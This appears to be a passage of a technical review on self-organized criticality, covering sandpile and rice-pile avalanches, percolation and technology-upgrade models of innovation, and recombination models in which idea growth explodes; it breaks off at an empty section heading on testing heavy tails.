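The load stays slightly above its critical value, by an amount proportional to h/ε. Dropping grains a tenth as often brings the pile ten times closer to its critical point. In a larger pile, a smaller share of topplings happens at an edge, which lowers ε, so grains have to be dropped even more slowly to keep the pile as close to that point.

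In the sandpile, rule 4 meets this condition completely, because no grain falls until the previous avalanche is over. When grains fall faster, avalanches merge into a continuous flow and the power law fades, as it did in Chu and Adami's simulations.

A second condition is a threshold that lets the pile store sand. Without one, each grain would move on as soon as it landed, and sand would leave as slowly and steadily as it arrived. The threshold gives even a three-by-three grid 262,144 stable arrangements, from empty to full, and the same grain can have very different effects depending on the arrangement it lands on.

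A threshold alone does not produce a power law. Bak and colleagues also studied a one-dimensional pile, a row of columns in which a grain slides down when the step below it is too high. The row fills until every step is at its limit, and each further grain then slides all the way to the end. Every slide triggers exactly one more, so *m* is 1, but without variation in the number of offspring there is no power law.

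### Leaks, refills and systems that hover

The sandpile also loses sand only at its edges. Lauritsen, Zapperi and Stanley added a leak to the mean-field pile in *Self-organized branching processes*, so that the two grains from a toppling site vanish with probability ε. The pile stays half full despite the leak, because each grain that arrives turns an empty site into a full one or a full site into an empty one, regardless of what happens to the grains afterwards. The branching number therefore settles at 1 − ε. The cutoff in avalanche size is near 2/ε², which is 20,000 topplings for a leak of 1% and 200 for a leak of 10%.

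Many natural systems replace their large losses, as a forest does when new trees grow between fires. Bonachela and Muñoz found that such refilling offsets the losses exactly only if someone picks the right rate. In one model with 32,768 sites, between avalanches they tried to load randomly chosen sites to the brink of toppling. With two attempts per trigger, avalanches stayed small. With eight, their sizes nearly followed a power law, and with 22 there was an excess of huge ones. Nothing in the model moves the rate towards eight, and the right rate doubles when the system becomes eight times as large.

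Bonachela and Muñoz simulated lossy systems with strong refilling and found that the load kept swinging above and below the critical point, a behavior they call self-organized quasi-criticality. A refill made the system supercritical, and the next large avalanche then left it well below the critical point. The swings had the same relative size in larger systems, whereas in an ordinary sandpile they shrink as the grid grows. The mix of subcritical and supercritical avalanches can produce what looks like a power law over a few orders of magnitude.

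They conclude that the forest-fire model belongs in this category, although it is a popular illustration of self-organized criticality. Early simulations seemed to show a critical state, but the apparent power law broke down in much larger ones.

A system that hovers around the critical point, *m* = 1, repeatedly becomes substantially supercritical for a time, whereas a large system that tunes itself exactly never rises far above that point. The hovering system's largest avalanches end because they use up what had accumulated.

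### Avalanches that sweep the whole system

In the ordinary sandpile, activity in one place makes sites elsewhere less stable only by giving them grains. Di Santo and colleagues changed this in a pile with random toppling. A site that received grains from two or more neighbours at once became easier to topple for one step. They call this facilitation.

The modified pile had two kinds of avalanche. Most were ordinary, and their sizes roughly followed a power law with an exponent of about 3/2. The others, called kings, ran through the entire system and were far more common than the power law would predict. The load rose slowly and then dropped sharply in a repeating sawtooth pattern.

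This happens because facilitation makes activity partly self-sustaining, so an avalanche can continue at a load too low to start one. A small patch of activity usually dies out, but one that exceeds a critical radius spreads at a steady speed until it has drained most of the pile. Because the pile tunes itself to a load at which the quiet and active states are equally stable, di Santo and colleagues call the process self-organized bistability. How often kings occur depends on the strength of facilitation. When facilitation was weak, the pile behaved like an ordinary sandpile, and when it was strong, kings dominated and the ordinary avalanches had a cutoff at a modest size. According to Buendía and colleagues, if such a system also leaks, it oscillates between the two states however large it is.

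Strong connections can have a similar effect. Turcotte describes a model of earthquakes in which a square array of blocks, joined by springs, is dragged over a rough surface. With stiff springs, small slips followed a power law, but slips involving every block also occurred at regular intervals. With soft springs, there were no large slips.

In both models, a power law among the small events would not show how large or frequent the biggest ones are. Extending it to larger sizes would badly underestimate them.

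### Real sand and real rice

Soon after 1987, physicists began dropping grains onto real piles and turning half-filled drums of sand. Turcotte reports that large slides came at fairly regular intervals in several experiments, while in others the slide sizes were close to a power law. One group found power laws in small sandpiles but not in large ones. The reason is probably inertia. A moving grain tends to keep moving and to drag others along, an effect that di Santo and colleagues compare to facilitation.

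Frette, Christensen and Malthe-Sørenssen (1996), in *Avalanche dynamics in a pile of rice*, used rice grains of different shapes. Avalanches followed a power-law distribution in piles of long grains but not in piles of rounder ones. The researchers thought this was because long grains have more friction and can pack together in more ways, which cancels the effect of inertia. Piles of long grains also developed steep local slopes, a sign that these grains could store more stress before they slipped.

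*Stretched exponentials and power laws in granular avalanching* attributes the difference to whether grains roll down the surface one by one or slide slowly together in clusters, and predicts a power law whenever the clusters dominate. A later experiment, *Avalanche dynamics, surface roughening and self-organized criticality* (2003), measured avalanches over the surface of a three-dimensional rice pile. Their size exponent was 1.21, and the cutoff grew roughly as the square of the pile's width. The cutoff's growth is stronger evidence of criticality than the exponent, because the cutoff in a critical pile should depend on the pile's size in a regular way.

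The rice experiments show that self-organized criticality can occur outside computer simulations, but also that it can easily fail. All the piles were made of rice that was added slowly, yet changing the shape of the grains was enough to remove the power law.

### Grains, thresholds and losses in research

Applying the sandpile model to research requires choosing what the grains represent. Knowledge is an awkward choice because it can spread to a new place without leaving the old one. A chemist who borrows a method from physics does not take it away from physicists. Researchers' time is a better candidate, since people who move into a new field leave their old one. A field might then "topple" when it becomes so crowded that many of its members move to neighbouring fields, and the system would lose time when people left research altogether.

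The grains could also be opportunities, such as problems that have become solvable but nobody has solved yet. The threshold would be the number of partial results or tools a problem needs before someone can solve it. This seems closer to how inventors describe their work, but it resembles the forest more than the sandpile. Opportunities disappear when people use them, and there is no obvious reason for new ones to appear at the right rate. Research of this kind would be more likely to hover around the critical point than to stay at it.

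Losses may also be too large for a wide power law. *A mathematical theory of citing*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, models citations as copied from the reference lists of recent papers. About a tenth of references go to new papers instead, which reduces copying as a leak reduces toppling. The branching number is then 0.9 and the cutoff is about 200 citations, but real citation counts follow a power law into the thousands. Simkin and Roychowdhury could extend the range only by assuming that some papers are inherently more citable.

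The slow drive is even harder to find in research. Researchers start on the next discovery before the consequences of the last one have played out, and large cascades may take decades. AI could speed up the supply of new starting points, the cascades that follow, or both, but only faster cascades would bring research closer to the sandpile's conditions.

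## Simulated innovation systems that produce avalanches

Economists and physicists who simulate innovation replace the sandpile with different systems. Some model a space of possible technologies that firms explore, while others model a network of firms that copy one another. All of these models produce avalanches, but the events in an avalanche may be discoveries, purchases or bankruptcies, depending on the model.

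### Discoveries that connect on a grid

Percolation theory describes how connected paths form in a random material, such as the channels that carry water into porous rock. *The discrete charm of the bourgeoisie* (Gerald Silverberg, 2002) suggested applying it to innovation avalanches. Silverberg and Verspagen then developed a simulation in *A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology* (2002), which appeared in a journal in 2005.

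*Adder* (Korhonen and Kasmire, 2012) represents potential technologies as sites on a grid, with related technologies side by side and better ones higher up. Each site is in one of four states: impossible, possible but undiscovered, discovered but not yet viable, or viable. A discovered technology becomes viable only when an unbroken path of discovered technologies connects it to the baseline at the bottom of the grid. Firms search at random near the best-practice frontier, which consists of the best viable technologies found so far. The search radius determines how far from the frontier they can look.

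Suppose the frontier in one column is at row 5, and firms can look five rows ahead. They have discovered the technologies in rows 7 to 10 but not the one in row 6, and no sideways path connects these four discoveries to the frontier, so they are not yet viable. When someone discovers row 6, five technologies become viable at once and the frontier jumps to row 10. An avalanche is the set of technologies that become viable together.

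Korhonen and Kasmire call a site like row 6 a keystone. It made the other discoveries usable but did not cause anyone to make them. *Building a FAIR, linked, and open data ecosystem* (Mustillo, 2026) gives the example of the electric bicycle, which required connecting bicycles to a battery that already existed.

How far the frontier can rise depends on the density, the share of sites that are possible. On a very large square grid where each site touches four others, a connected path of possible sites crosses the grid only if the density is above about 59.3%. Below that density, the frontier eventually reaches a dead end. Above it, a path up exists, but firms may miss it because it may run sideways or down before it rises. When Silverberg and Verspagen increased the search radius, the frontier got stuck less often and innovations came faster, up to a plateau.

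The critical density is much higher than in a simple branching process. A path that enters a site can continue to three other neighboring sites, so if paths never met, a density of one third would bring the branching number *m* to 1. On a grid, another path has already reached many of those neighbors.

Near the critical density, the largest innovations in Silverberg and Verspagen's simulations seemed to follow a power law with infinite variance. At higher densities, a lognormal seemed to fit better, probably because paths are plentiful and a single missing technology seldom holds back many others. Nothing in the model adjusts the density, so a power law appears only if the modeller picks a value near the critical one.

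Mustillo varied both the density of discoveries and the connections between them in a model of how political scientists might adopt new ways of handling data. In this version, the discoveries already exist, and an innovation spreads from the bottom of the grid through every discovery connected to it. At a density of 55%, the innovation reached on average 12.9% of the discoveries. When half of the sites could also connect diagonally, it reached 90.9% at the same density. Diagonal links on every site would lower the critical density to about 41%.

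Results also varied widely near the critical point. At a density of 60% with no diagonal links, the innovation reached between 12% and 85% of the discoveries, depending on the run. The runs differed only in the random placement of the discoveries.

### Firms that move towards progress

In *Self-organization of R&D search in complex technology spaces* (2005; journal version 2007), Silverberg and Verspagen let firms choose where to search. They also replaced possible and impossible sites with technologies whose difficulty is drawn from a lognormal distribution. A firm that innovates successfully gets a larger research budget. In one version of the model, each firm stays in its own region of the grid. In the other, firms compare recent progress in nearby regions and tend to move to where it has been fastest.

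Innovation sizes were roughly lognormal, with no heavy tail, when firms were stationary. When firms moved, the sizes were far more skewed and followed a power law over at least two orders of magnitude, with a slope close to one on a logarithmic plot. The moving firms quickly gathered into clusters, and clustering then fluctuated around a high level. Silverberg and Verspagen conclude that firms organizing themselves this way bring about self-organized criticality.

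The physics of invasion percolation, the basis of the earlier model, suggests how this could happen. When a fluid pushes into rock, it always enters the least resistant pore it touches. It goes around the more resistant pores, and the highest resistance it regularly has to overcome settles at the percolation threshold without anyone choosing a critical density. Firms that follow recent progress go around difficult technologies in a similar way, whereas stationary firms have to get through whatever lies ahead of them.

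The comparison is good evidence that the movement of firms can create a heavy tail, because both versions draw their difficulties from the same kind of distribution. It is weaker evidence that the system has reached a critical point. Moving firms concentrate their research in a few places, and success there increases their budgets. This rich-get-richer process might make a few innovations very large even if the system is not at a critical point. Researchers could test for a critical point by enlarging the grid and checking whether the cutoff grows in a regular way, as it did in the rice piles.

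### Neighbours that upgrade to stay compatible

New technology also has to spread. Arenas, Díaz-Guilera and colleagues, in *Self-organized evolution in socio-economic environments*, simulated agents, which could be people or firms, arranged in a ring. Each has a technology level and works with its two neighbours. A higher level earns more, but a mismatch with a neighbour is costly, and the cost can be greater for the more advanced partner. The rules are:

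1. An agent chosen at random innovates, which raises its level by a random amount between 0 and 1.
2. Other agents compare their own level with those of their two neighbours and adopt whichever pays best.
3. The next innovation occurs only when nobody wants to change any more.

The size of an avalanche is the number of agents whose level changes. An agent never falls below a level it has reached by innovating.

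The outcome depends on *k*, the extra cost of being ahead of a neighbour rather than behind. Take an agent with one neighbour at its own level and the other ahead by a gap Δ. If it upgrades, it earns Δ more from each partnership, or 2Δ in total. But it is then ahead of one neighbour instead of behind the other, which costs it an extra k(1 − e^(−Δ)). It therefore upgrades if

k < 2Δ/(1 − e^(−Δ)).

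The right-hand side is close to 2 for a tiny gap and 3.16 for a gap of 1, the largest gap a single innovation can open. If *k* is 2 or less, even the smallest innovation spreads around the whole ring, and all agents always have the same technology. Low incompatibility costs therefore produce system-wide waves, which are the supercritical extreme.

At *k* = 3, an innovation has to be larger than 0.87 to spread around a level ring. When *k* is above 3.16, no single innovation is large enough, so gaps have to build up first. At *k* = 4, the gap must reach 1.59, about three average innovations by the same agent. At the subcritical extreme, where *k* is very high, hardly anyone copies a neighbour, and almost every avalanche consists of the innovator alone.

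In between, avalanches come in all sizes. A longer study of the same model, *Self-organized criticality in evolutionary systems with local interaction*, finds power laws for *k* between about 3.5 and 30. At *k* = 4, the power law held for rings of 1,024 to 32,768 agents. Avalanche sizes vary so much because some agents on the ring are further behind than others. A wave of upgrades passes through agents that are far behind and stops at those that have recently advanced, because their remaining gap is too small to justify the cost of upgrading.

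Unevenness is similar to the load of a sandpile, since innovations add to it and waves of copying reduce it. If the ring starts out level, its unevenness grows on its own and then settles at a steady average. However, avalanche sizes follow a power law only if *k* is in the right range, and nothing in the model changes *k*. The longer study suggests that competition between organizations might favour values of *k* near 3.5, where performance is best, but the simulations do not include this competition.

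Performance here means ρ, the average rise in technology level per upgrade, counting innovators' own upgrades. If everyone copies each innovation at once, each agent rises by only as much as the innovator did, so ρ is 0.5, the size of an average innovation. It is also 0.5 if nobody copies, because the only upgrades are the innovations themselves. In the critical range between these extremes, gaps build up before agents copy, so the average upgrade is larger.

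In the simulations, the total advance from an avalanche of size *s* grew roughly as s^1.2, so in an avalanche ten times as large, each participant advanced about 1.6 times as far. If the frequency of avalanches falls as s^(−γ), dividing the average advance by the average size gives

ρ ∝ Σ s^(1.2−γ) / Σ s^(1−γ),

where both sums run up to the number of agents, *n*. When γ is below 2, the largest avalanches dominate both sums, and ρ grows as n^0.2. A higher *k* makes large avalanches rarer, which is why ρ peaks at the lower edge of the critical range.

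This result depends on treating every upgrade as a cost. Copying never raises an agent above its most advanced neighbour, so the highest level on the ring can rise only through innovation, and by at most 0.5 per innovation on average. A ring in which everyone copies at once reaches that maximum. Progress per innovation is therefore greatest when *k* is 2 or less, which is outside the critical range. A critical ring would be best for a company that pays for each new machine, but users might not care how many upgrades a better technology took.

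In *Modelling diffusion of innovations in a social network*, Guardiola, Díaz-Guilera and colleagues simplified the model by dropping compatibility. An agent copies a neighbour that is ahead by at least a fixed cost *C*, and the average innovation is again 0.5. At *C* = 0.5 the agents on the ring stayed at almost the same level, and at *C* = 5 their levels became very uneven. At *C* = 3, avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 1.72. The peak of ρ again grew as about n^0.2, so this result does not depend on the details of the compatibility costs.

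They also warn that in a finite population, a single critical point can look like a range of critical values. This may explain the range from 3.5 to 30 in the earlier model. If so, *k* would need much more precise tuning in a very large population than the simulations suggest.

Better communication also moves the critical point. Guardiola and colleagues studied a version in which every agent can see every other agent's technology. The cost that maximizes ρ then grows without limit as the population grows. According to their approximate calculation, a typical avalanche at any fixed cost involves the same share of the population, whatever the population's size. That share is about a twelfth if the cost is six times the average innovation. A large research community that shares its results openly might therefore be closer to system-wide avalanches than a ring of neighbours.

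### Information that spreads between industries

In the upgrade models, agents only copy technology that another agent already has. *Innovation Waves, Self-organised Criticality and Technological Convergence* (Andergassen, Nardini and Ricottilli, 2003) also models how an innovation in one industry helps another industry make a different innovation. Each sector in the model has a leader, which tries to innovate, and followers, which imitate it. Leaders learn from the leaders of other sectors whose technologies they can understand.

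A complex technology takes time to learn, so the leading firm in a sector collects information about it one bit at a time. When the firm knows enough, it innovates, and leaders in other sectors can then learn from it. An innovation wave is a series of such innovations across sectors. Within each sector, a wave of imitation follows as the other firms catch up with their leader.

The bits are like grains of sand, and the number a leader needs is like the toppling threshold. Andergassen and colleagues assume that a bit gets through with an average probability of 1 − α/J, where *J* is the number of sectors and α is the number of sectors at or below which no useful information passes. They reason that a more specialized economy has more firms with different but related knowledge.

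A simplified version of the model shows how this probability affects the branching number. Suppose each innovation sends one bit to each of *S* other leaders, and a leader needs *B* bits to innovate. In a large, well-mixed economy, a leader is equally likely to have any number of bits from 0 to B − 1, so each bit that arrives completes a set with probability 1/B. The branching number is then

m = (S/B)(1 − α/J).

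If a leader needs as many bits as it has neighbours, the first factor is 1. This case is equivalent to the leaky sandpile of Lauritsen, Zapperi and Stanley, with lost information as the leak. The branching number is then 0.9 in an economy with ten times the minimum number of sectors and 0.99 in one with a hundred times. It is lower if technologies are harder to learn, so that *B* is larger than *S*, and can exceed 1 if they are easier.

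As in the leaky sandpile, the bits that leaders hold settle at a steady level, but the losses and the threshold determine the value at which *m* settles. In this simplified version, neither the losses nor the threshold changes by itself. The economy would be near-critical only if it had many sectors and its technologies happened to need about as many bits as each innovation sends out.

### Innovation and business cycles

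*Technological innovation, business cycles and self-organized criticality in market economies* (2012) uses a model that tunes itself to a critical state. Per Bak and Kim Sneppen devised the original version to explain waves of extinction. In their version, each site on a grid represents a species with a fitness between 0 and 1. At every step, the least fit species and its neighbours get new random fitness values.

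On a square grid, low fitness values gradually disappear until nearly every species is above a threshold of about 0.33. Replacing one species can then push a neighbour below the threshold, so that it may soon be replaced too. An avalanche is a run of replacements that lasts until every species is above the threshold again, and avalanche sizes follow a power law. The threshold arises without tuning because the rule always acts on the weakest species, just as an invading fluid always enters the weakest pore.

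In the economic version, the chain reactions represent innovations that create some businesses and destroy others. According to the 2012 study, the model's booms and recessions are very similar to GDP fluctuations in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies. The study presents the model as an alternative to the common view that outside shocks cause business cycles.

The match is interesting, but GDP is an indirect measure of innovation. Oil prices, interest rates and financial crises also affect it, and chain reactions among businesses could spread those disturbances much as they spread the effects of innovation. A more direct test would check whether recessions and expansions followed the spread of identifiable innovations through the industries that used them.

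### Assumptions and evidence

The modellers chose rules that favour power laws, though they did not put power laws directly into these simulations. Percolation produces clusters of all sizes near its critical density, whatever the sites represent. Physicists knew that Bak and Sneppen's model was critical before anyone compared it with business cycles. In the upgrade models, no agent innovates until the previous avalanche is over, which *Self-organized criticality in evolutionary systems with local interaction* calls a "convenient but extreme assumption". The paper argues that the results would be similar if copying were merely much faster than innovation.

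Arenas and colleagues also argue more generally that large, critical economies progress more efficiently. They assume that the sizes of avalanches and the advances they bring follow power laws, and derive the efficiency from the exponents. The simulations support those assumptions for a ring of agents, but the argument gives no independent reason to think that a real economy is critical.

Comparisons with data are scarce. The business-cycle study compares its results with economic records, but the upgrade studies report only simulations and calculations and do not estimate *k* or *C* for a real technology. Mustillo illustrates rapid change with charts of how often political scientists mention Twitter and newspapers, but does not use the charts to estimate the density of discoveries.

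Silverberg and Verspagen designed their percolation model with known features of innovation in mind, including that innovations cluster in time and that their sizes are highly skewed. Korhonen and Kasmire agree that the model reproduces the clustering, both in time and among related technologies. This is a modest success, given how the model was designed and that other models can produce the same patterns. Korhonen and Kasmire also object that the model's technologies have no parts. Each technology is either feasible or not, so in the model a better battery cannot improve every device that contains one.

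### What stops runaway growth

An avalanche ends for a different reason in each model, and making the system supercritical does not always lead to runaway growth:

| Model | Why an avalanche ends | What happens above the critical point |
|---|---|---|
| Percolation | No more existing discoveries connect to the frontier | The frontier can keep rising, but only as fast as firms make discoveries |
| Technology upgrades | The remaining gaps are too small to justify copying | Every innovation spreads to everyone, then stops |
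| Information between sectors | Too few leaders have enough information to innovate | Innovations multiply until learning or profits limit them |
| Business cycles | Every site is above the threshold | The model returns to its critical point |

Runaway growth is impossible by construction in the upgrade models. Their avalanches consist of agents adopting existing technology, which does not make anyone more likely to invent something else. Here *m* is the number of further adoptions that each adoption triggers, and each invention triggers no further inventions. Even at the supercritical extreme, technology advances at a steady average of 0.5 per innovation.

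In the model of Andergassen and colleagues, firms put all their profits into better methods of production, and growth can reinforce itself. Higher profits fund more investment, which increases demand and supports further search. Limits on how fast firms can learn restrain this process, as do imitators, who eventually bring an innovator's profits back to normal.

Firms in Silverberg and Verspagen's model also gain larger research budgets when they succeed, so one innovation can help pay for the next. This feedback could speed up the search without limit if budgets kept growing and technologies did not become harder to find, but the model's grid already contains every technology that firms could discover. Mustillo acknowledges the same limitation in the later percolation model, whose space is fixed and bounded, whereas real research keeps opening up new areas.

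## Models of recombining ideas in which growth explodes

Models of recombination have no fixed grid of technologies to exhaust, because people can try to combine each new idea with every earlier one. According to *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025), the view of innovation as recombination goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, and Martin Weitzman gave it a mathematical form in 1998. The mathematics has developed well since then, but the evidence is still limited and often inconclusive.

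### Why the branching number rises

If each idea triggers others by itself, the branching number *m* need not depend on how many ideas already exist. If ideas work in pairs, each new idea opens as many new pairs as there are existing ideas. Suppose that every pair has a 0.5% chance of yielding a further idea, and credit that idea to the newer of its two parents. The branching number is then 0.5% of the stock:

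| Ideas in stock | Possible pairs | New pairs opened by one more idea | *m* with pairing | *m* if ideas work alone (example) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 |

The system becomes critical at 200 ideas, although no pair has become any easier to combine.

A large cascade of ideas raises *m* because it adds to the stock of ideas, which remain available afterwards, whereas a large avalanche in a sandpile sheds grains and so lowers *m*. With 190 ideas, *m* is 0.95, and a cascade of 20 more raises it to 1.05. Recombination alone therefore moves a system past the critical point instead of keeping it there.

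### Explosions that start from one invention

*The Interacting Branching Process as a Simple Model of Innovation* (Sood, Mathieu and colleagues, 2010) describes a cascade in which inventions combine to produce new ones. It starts with one invention. In each generation, every new invention pairs with every existing invention, including itself, and each pair produces a Poisson-distributed number of offspring with a small mean *p*, so when there are *N* inventions, each new one has *pN* offspring on average. In the basic version, inventions are never lost.

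An ordinary branching process has a sharp boundary, or phase transition, at a branching number of *m* = 1. Earlier models of recombination, which tracked only averages, had one too, and a small initial set of inventions always died out in them. Sood and colleagues showed that the boundary disappears once chance is included. A cascade that has lasted *g* generations contains at least *g* inventions, so *m* is at least *pg*. If the cascade survives for about 1/*p* generations, *m* must pass 1, and the cascade then has a good chance of never ending. The chance of surviving forever is therefore above zero for every positive *p*.

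For small *p*, that chance falls roughly as e^(−0.89/p), which is about 10^−39 when *p* is 1%. But a system that already has many more than 1/*p* inventions almost certainly explodes. So in practice there is still something like a boundary in the number of existing inventions.

Cascades that survive go through a long bottleneck in which most generations contain a single new invention. If *p* is one in a million, generations with two new inventions begin to appear after roughly 1,000 generations, and generations with three after roughly 10,000. The explosive phase begins after about 670,000 generations.

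Growth is then faster than exponential, because the number of new inventions and the number of possible partners rise together. If a generation has *S* new inventions, the next has on average *pNS*, which is at least *pS*² because *N* includes the new ones. With *p* = 1% and a generation of 200, the next four generations would have at least 400, 1,600, 25,600 and 6.6 million inventions if each were of average size. An ordinary cascade with *m* fixed at 2 would reach only 3,200 by the fourth generation.

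Sood and colleagues compare the bottleneck to the Dark Ages before the Renaissance, and the explosion to the rush of discoveries that follows a landmark invention. The comparison covers only how a burst begins, because historical bursts ended and nothing in the basic model would end one.

### The flat stretch and the sudden rise

Inventions can also have more than two parents. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, let any set of existing items produce a new one and also let items disappear. When there are *n* items, the rates of births and deaths are

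λ_n = Σ α_i C(n, i) and μn.

Here C(n, i) is the number of different sets of *i* items, α_i is the rate at which one such set yields a new item, and μ is the rate at which each item is lost. In their main example α_i = Pα^i, so each extra component makes success less likely by the same factor. The birth rate then simplifies to

λ_n = P[(1 + α)^n − 1].

Without losses, the average wait for the next item is 1/λ_n. These waits shrink so quickly that their infinite sum is finite, so the number of items reaches infinity in a finite time.

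With 10 items at the start, α = 0.01 and P = 1, the explosion comes after 242 time units on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The first new item appears after nearly 10 units. The stock reaches 100 items after about 195 units, roughly four-fifths of the time to the explosion. It takes another 47 units to reach 1,000 items and then only about 0.005 units to become infinite.

Steel and colleagues proved that, even with losses, the process always either explodes or dies out. In ten simulated runs with μ = 0.01, seven exploded and three died out. The ratio of births to deaths, which plays the role of *m* here, was 1.05 at 10 items and 1.7 at 100. The runs therefore began near-critical and could at first either explode or die out. Once a run had about 100 items, it soon exploded.

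The journal version of the paper, *Dynamics of a birth–death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2020), warns against taking the infinity literally. Infinity here means only a sudden rise to a very large but finite value. The paper's example is a 1960 article in *Science* whose growth equation had the world's population reaching infinity in 2026. The equation fitted the past well, but population growth has been slowing since the 1960s.

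Steel and colleagues point out that world GDP followed a similar curve, growing very slowly until about 1850 and steeply afterwards. They acknowledge that outside changes, such as mass production and computing, could also explain the curve. The resemblance is weak evidence for recombination, since many growth models can produce a flat stretch followed by a rise.

### Why obsolescence rarely restores the balance

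In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) tested how exactly forgetting and obsolescence would have to match the growing number of combinations to offset it. TAP stands for the theory of the adjacent possible, and "the adjacent possible" is Stuart Kauffman's term for things one step beyond what already exists. The equation is a version of the same model without chance.

In one example, births and deaths balanced when 0.5% of items disappeared at each step. With no losses, growth exploded after 85 steps. A loss rate of 0.49% delayed the explosion to 327 steps and a rate of 0.4999% delayed it to 686, while rates above 0.5% led to extinction. The balance is unstable because adding an item raises births more than deaths, and removing one lowers births more than deaths.

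Sood and colleagues found a similar result when they let old inventions die. If inventions last on average more than about 0.39/*p* generations, surviving cascades go through the bottleneck and explode as before. With shorter lifetimes, a surviving cascade can hover at a low level for a very long time until chance takes it past a point of no return. An observer would see a stable system suddenly take off without any change in its parameters.

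### A race between innovation and exnovation

A balance can last if growth depends on the people at the frontier instead of the whole stock of ideas. *Innovation-exnovation dynamics on trees and trusses* (Lee and Ortega-Díaz, 2025) models such a system. Exnovation is the loss of old possibilities through obsolescence, disuse or forgetting. In the model, ideas lie along parallel branches between two moving fronts. Discoveries push one front forward, and exnovation removes ideas from the rear. Agents, such as firms, enter the space between the fronts, copy themselves towards newer ideas, and eventually leave.

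In simplified form, the length *L* of a branch changes at the rate

dL/dt = In₀ − v,

where n₀ is the number of agents at the innovation front, *I* is how easily they make discoveries, and *v* is the speed of exnovation. The length is steady when n₀ = v/I. This balance can be stable because a front that moves quickly leaves many of its agents behind, which slows it down. Lee and Ortega-Díaz find five regimes:

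| Regime | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Runaway | Innovation outpaces exnovation, and the space of live ideas grows without limit |
| Collapsed | Exnovation catches up with innovation, and the space disappears |
| Steady | The two fronts move at the same speed |
| Bistable | The space either settles or runs away, depending on where it starts |
| Low-density | The space is stable and large but has fewer than one agent per idea, and changes little |

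Links between branches speed up innovation, since an advance on one branch can carry others forward, but they also spread obsolescence. In the model, obsolescence can be the stronger effect, because only the leading idea on a branch can open a new one, whereas obsolescence can spread from any idea the rear front has passed. Adding links can therefore cause a collapse.

When there are many branches, the steady regime with more than one agent per idea occurs in only a small fraction of the possible settings. The rates of discovery and exnovation are fixed, so the system does not adjust itself towards those settings. The model also leaves out combinations of several ideas, and including them would make a balance harder to keep.

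### The cost of failed combinations

Most combinations fail, and testing them takes resources. In Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, a society has to pay for its experiments out of what its technology produces. One string of zeros and ones represents its technology, and another represents its needs and problems. The match between them, *E*, runs from 0 to 1. The society's resources are

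R = C_S E − C_T(1 − E),

where C_S and C_T are the lengths of the needs string and the technology string. These resources determine how many changes the society can try in each generation. A change adds, removes or flips one digit in either string. The society adopts some changes at random and others only if they improve the match.

If both strings have length *C*, resources equal C(2E − 1), so greater complexity raises resources only if the match, *E*, is above 0.5. With a match of 0.9, resources rise from 80 at length 100 to 800 at length 1,000. With a match of 0.4, the same growth in complexity turns a deficit of 20 into one of 200.

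Winters and Charbonneau simulated 1,000 societies for each combination of settings, all starting with strings of length two. The vast majority ran out of resources and stopped changing. Open-ended growth was extremely rare and required strong selection on both technology and needs, along with enough random change to keep disturbing them. Their result differs so much from those of the explosive models because failed experiments use up no resources in those models. Real research lies somewhere in between, since failures use up time and money but seldom leave a whole society unable to experiment.

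### When attention is the limit

Weitzman argued that the capacity to test combinations, rather than the number available, would eventually limit growth. Suppose researchers can test 20,000 pairs of ideas per generation, each with a 0.5% chance of success. Once the stock of ideas is large enough to supply that many pairs, researchers produce about 100 new ideas per generation, however much larger the stock becomes. Each generation is then as large as the last, so *m* is 1.

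The limit works like the full grid in Chu and Adami's simulations, but it holds *m* at 1 only while research effort is constant. If the number of tests grows by 5% per generation, *m* is 1.05.

Swedish industrial records suggest that some such limit exists. Taalbi (2022), in *Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible*, studied new products from the engineering industry between 1908 and 2016 and found that an organization's rate of innovation rose in proportion to its cumulative number of innovations. With unlimited recombination, the rate would have risen more than proportionally, and one company would eventually have dominated. The finding is evidence against faster-than-exponential growth within companies, but not against runaway growth in general, because a rate proportional to the cumulative number of innovations still produces exponential growth.

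Attention can also become too concentrated. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) traced ideas through 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025, counting each distinct noun in regular use as an idea. The number of active ideas rose towards a higher ceiling after AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and again after the transformer. It later fell below the ceiling both times, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. Keyword use became more unequal from 2017 to 2025, with its Gini coefficient rising from 0.26 to 0.33 on a scale of 0 to 1.

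Lu and colleagues argue that a successful approach draws researchers away from the variety of ideas that its successor would need. In a pairing model, this would lower *m* after a large burst. Self-organized criticality requires both this drop and a process that reliably raises *m* again. Their account lacks the second, and they worry that the next breakthrough may not come. Counting nouns is also a crude way to count ideas, because a new word may be a new name for an old idea.

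### Reading a record of past bursts

If *m* rises with the stock of ideas, a system can produce bursts of many sizes just by passing through the critical point. In the pairing example, *m* rises from 0.9 to 1.1 as the stock grows from 180 to 220 ideas, which takes about ten years at 2% growth per year. In theory, cascades spread over about four orders of magnitude when *m* is between 0.99 and 1.01, but the system crosses that range in one year. The range also covers only four ideas, so a single modest cascade would carry the system out of it. A wide power law could develop during the crossing only if *p* were very small and the stock very large.

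The sizes of past cascades might not show that the system was changing. In one simulated run without losses, Steel and colleagues counted how many later items descended from each item. The counts roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 1.2, even though the run was heading for explosive growth. They identified the power law by fitting a straight line to the more common values. This is not a strict test, but many researchers have found apparent power laws in the same way.

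Smooth growth does not indicate when an explosion will come. Cortês and colleagues simulated a system in which items improved individually by 1% per step and only rarely combined. Growth was almost perfectly exponential for about 200 steps and then exploded.

We can't infer that research will stay near-critical without knowing what ended its earlier bursts. If the useful combinations ran out, more researchers would not have prolonged the bursts much. But if nobody had time to test the remaining combinations, the same field could have a much higher *m* once testing became faster. Papers and patents mostly record the combinations that worked, so they seldom show why a burst ended.

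## How to test whether a heavy tail comes from criticality

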